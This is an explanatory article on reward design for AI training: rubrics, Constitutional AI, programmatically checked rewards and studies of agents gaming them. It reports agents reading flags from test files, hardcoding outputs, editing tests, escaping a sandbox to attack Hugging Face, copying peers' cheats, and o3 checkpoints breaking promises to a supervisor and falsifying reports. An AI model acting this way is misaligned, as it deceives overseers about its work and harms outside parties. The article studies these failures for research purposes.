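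A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain and assigns points to each item. For HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations. For the child's rash, a rubric might give five points for asking the child's age and subtract eight for stating a dose without knowing the age.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such lists of criteria as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a language model checking each answer against them. The best version scored more than a quarter higher on HealthBench than a model trained with a judge that gave a single overall rating. But language models wrote the training rubrics, guided by reference answers, so the experiment doesn't show what a large set of expert-written rubrics would achieve. A checklist is also easy to game if most items reward mentioning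 something, because an answer that mentions everything will do well. Items that subtract points for errors make this harder.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgements of harmfulness with a short list of written principles. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers in light of a principle, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. A model then compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model. Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful than one trained by ordinary RLHF, and it was less evasive.

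Bai and colleagues also reported over-optimisation, in which models trained for too long became too harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. The principles did not call for that phrase. Bad principles are a separate risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found this with instructions for promoting social harmony, under which the grader had to reward answers that avoided correcting the user.

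The original argument for human-preference feedback was appealing because people could recognise quality without specifying it. Marked passages, rubrics and principles all require someone to name the qualities that matter, and they seem to work better partly for that reason. This makes them an odd defence of the original argument, since a long, well-chosen list of explicit criteria resembles a good metric as much as a rater's gut feeling.

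### Rewards that a program can check

When a program can check a task's result, developers can use it instead of a human rater. But the program checks only the result, and an agent (a model that acts by itself with tools such as a browser and a command line) can often get that result in a way nobody intended.

The security company Dreadnode measured how much cheating can inflate a model's score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports on 22 models that attempted 23 hacking exercises, which require finding a hidden string called a flag. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. In the other passes, they used shortcuts such as searching the web for a published solution or reading the flag from the evaluation's own files.

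Telling the models not to cheat helped, but not enough. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. Cheating also involved less web searching and more probing of the test infrastructure. An earlier check by NIST, the US standards agency, found only four cases of agents using online solutions to solve similar exercises, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. That check looked for one kind of cheating in older models, so the two results are compatible.

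Reinforcement learning probably contributes to the problem. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Of two closely related DeepSeek models, the one trained with reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts far more often. Hardening the environments against shortcuts reduced the exploit rate.

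Human-like judgement can help catch models that game automated tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems where they could easily cheat by hardcoding the expected outputs or editing the tests. A language model that judged the agents' work was very good at catching clear cases, while extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Cheating can also spread when agents share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's submission. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Catching cheats is therefore not enough if they stay in the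 shared record, where other agents can still learn from them.

### Acemoglu's case for simpler metrics

The economist Daron Acemoglu draws nearly the opposite lesson from these failures. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he attributes them to reinforcement learning that uses imperfect quantitative measures. He counts user approval as one of these measures, along with engagement, task completion and benchmarks. He recommends using simpler metrics that are harder to game and confining models to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

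The main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Acemoglu quotes the reasoning of one agent, which acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The score counted only success on the test, so it gave no weight to damage elsewhere.

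However, simpler metrics are often easier to game, as with ROUGE, which is very simple and very easy to game. Acemoglu's argument is stronger where the problem is careless construction. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past incidents of benchmark gaming into eight recurring flaws and turns them into a checklist for designers, who can fix such flaws without capturing the whole of human judgement.

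Narrow domains don't solve the measurement problem either. *Better Call Reward* tested a model in the field Acemoglu names, and training raised the model's score for citations and legal language while the true reward stayed flat. A narrow domain can limit the damage, however. A legal assistant without command-line access may write a bad brief, but it won't break into servers.

Acemoglu also suspects that retraining a whole general-purpose model on each new task distorts its behaviour on other tasks, though he concedes that nobody can know this for sure. If so, separate applications for separate jobs would be safer. Fast Company Middle East reports that he is working on targeted AI tools of this sort, including one to give lawyers better information for settlements. Comparing such a tool with a general model on the same cases would be useful.

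In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), Joshua Gans accepts that people always choose what a model optimises, and that they can choose badly, but argues that confining AI to approved domains would discourage experimentation and leave it in the hands of a few. Gans would rather deal with problems after they appear, as people do with each other's failings. This is reasonable for mistakes that somebody notices, but it suits flattery less well, because users may be pleased for years with flattery that harms them.

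The two proposals overlap. A lawyer's rubric for one type of contract is a fairly simple metric in a narrow domain, and it also records expert judgement in detail.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

Better feedback brings the reward closer to the goal, but a model could still learn to pursue the reward instead of the goal. Its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) found a way to tell which one a model is pursuing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

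Simply telling a model what the grader wants is a poor test, because the model may not believe it or may recognise the setup as a test. The researchers instead fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For the first copy, these described a grader that rewards some feature $f$, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, and a developer $D$ that wants the opposite. For the second copy they swapped the two. The measure is the difference in how often the copies produce $f$:

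$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Both copies read about both options, so a general increase in attention to one option should cancel out. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

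| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it received any of the documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't cause its dishonesty. The documents about honesty made it honest, but apparently only while it treated honesty as advantageous.

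*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a similar result from a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports. Across coding tests, the gap tended to grow during training whenever the grader was one of the two authorities compared, but stayed comparatively flat between other authorities, such as users and company leadership. The method also passed a check, finding a gap of 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat, against 33 in the original. That comparison measured coding style rather than cheating, so it gives some support to Acemoglu's suspicion that narrow training has broad effects.

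Højmark and colleagues studied a model without the safety training that a released version gets, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. Even so, this is the best evidence for the last problem on Casper and colleagues' list. The grader in these documents was automated, but the mechanism doesn't require an automated grader. Even a model trained by a thoughtful panel of experts could learn to do what it believes the panel rewards, and its behaviour when it believes nobody is grading would then be unpredictable. Training against misbehaviour may only change the model's beliefs about what earns a reward.

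### Whether newer models cheat less

Some newer models seem to cheat much less. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results across 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 come from Faisal.

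| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the estimates are rough, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Some of the models from the same company also differ in size, so they aren't a clean comparison of old and new. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

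Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on slightly older models show no such decline. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports cheating rates on hacking exercises of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs per model, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The improvement may have come with later models, or hacking exercises may lead to more cheating than office work does. Vaid's agents cheated often in November 2026, so a low rate on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

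A reward-seeking model would also produce a low cheating rate if it recognised the test. Once customers start choosing models by their cheating scores, developers will have a reason to train for those scores. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, which should at least slow this down.
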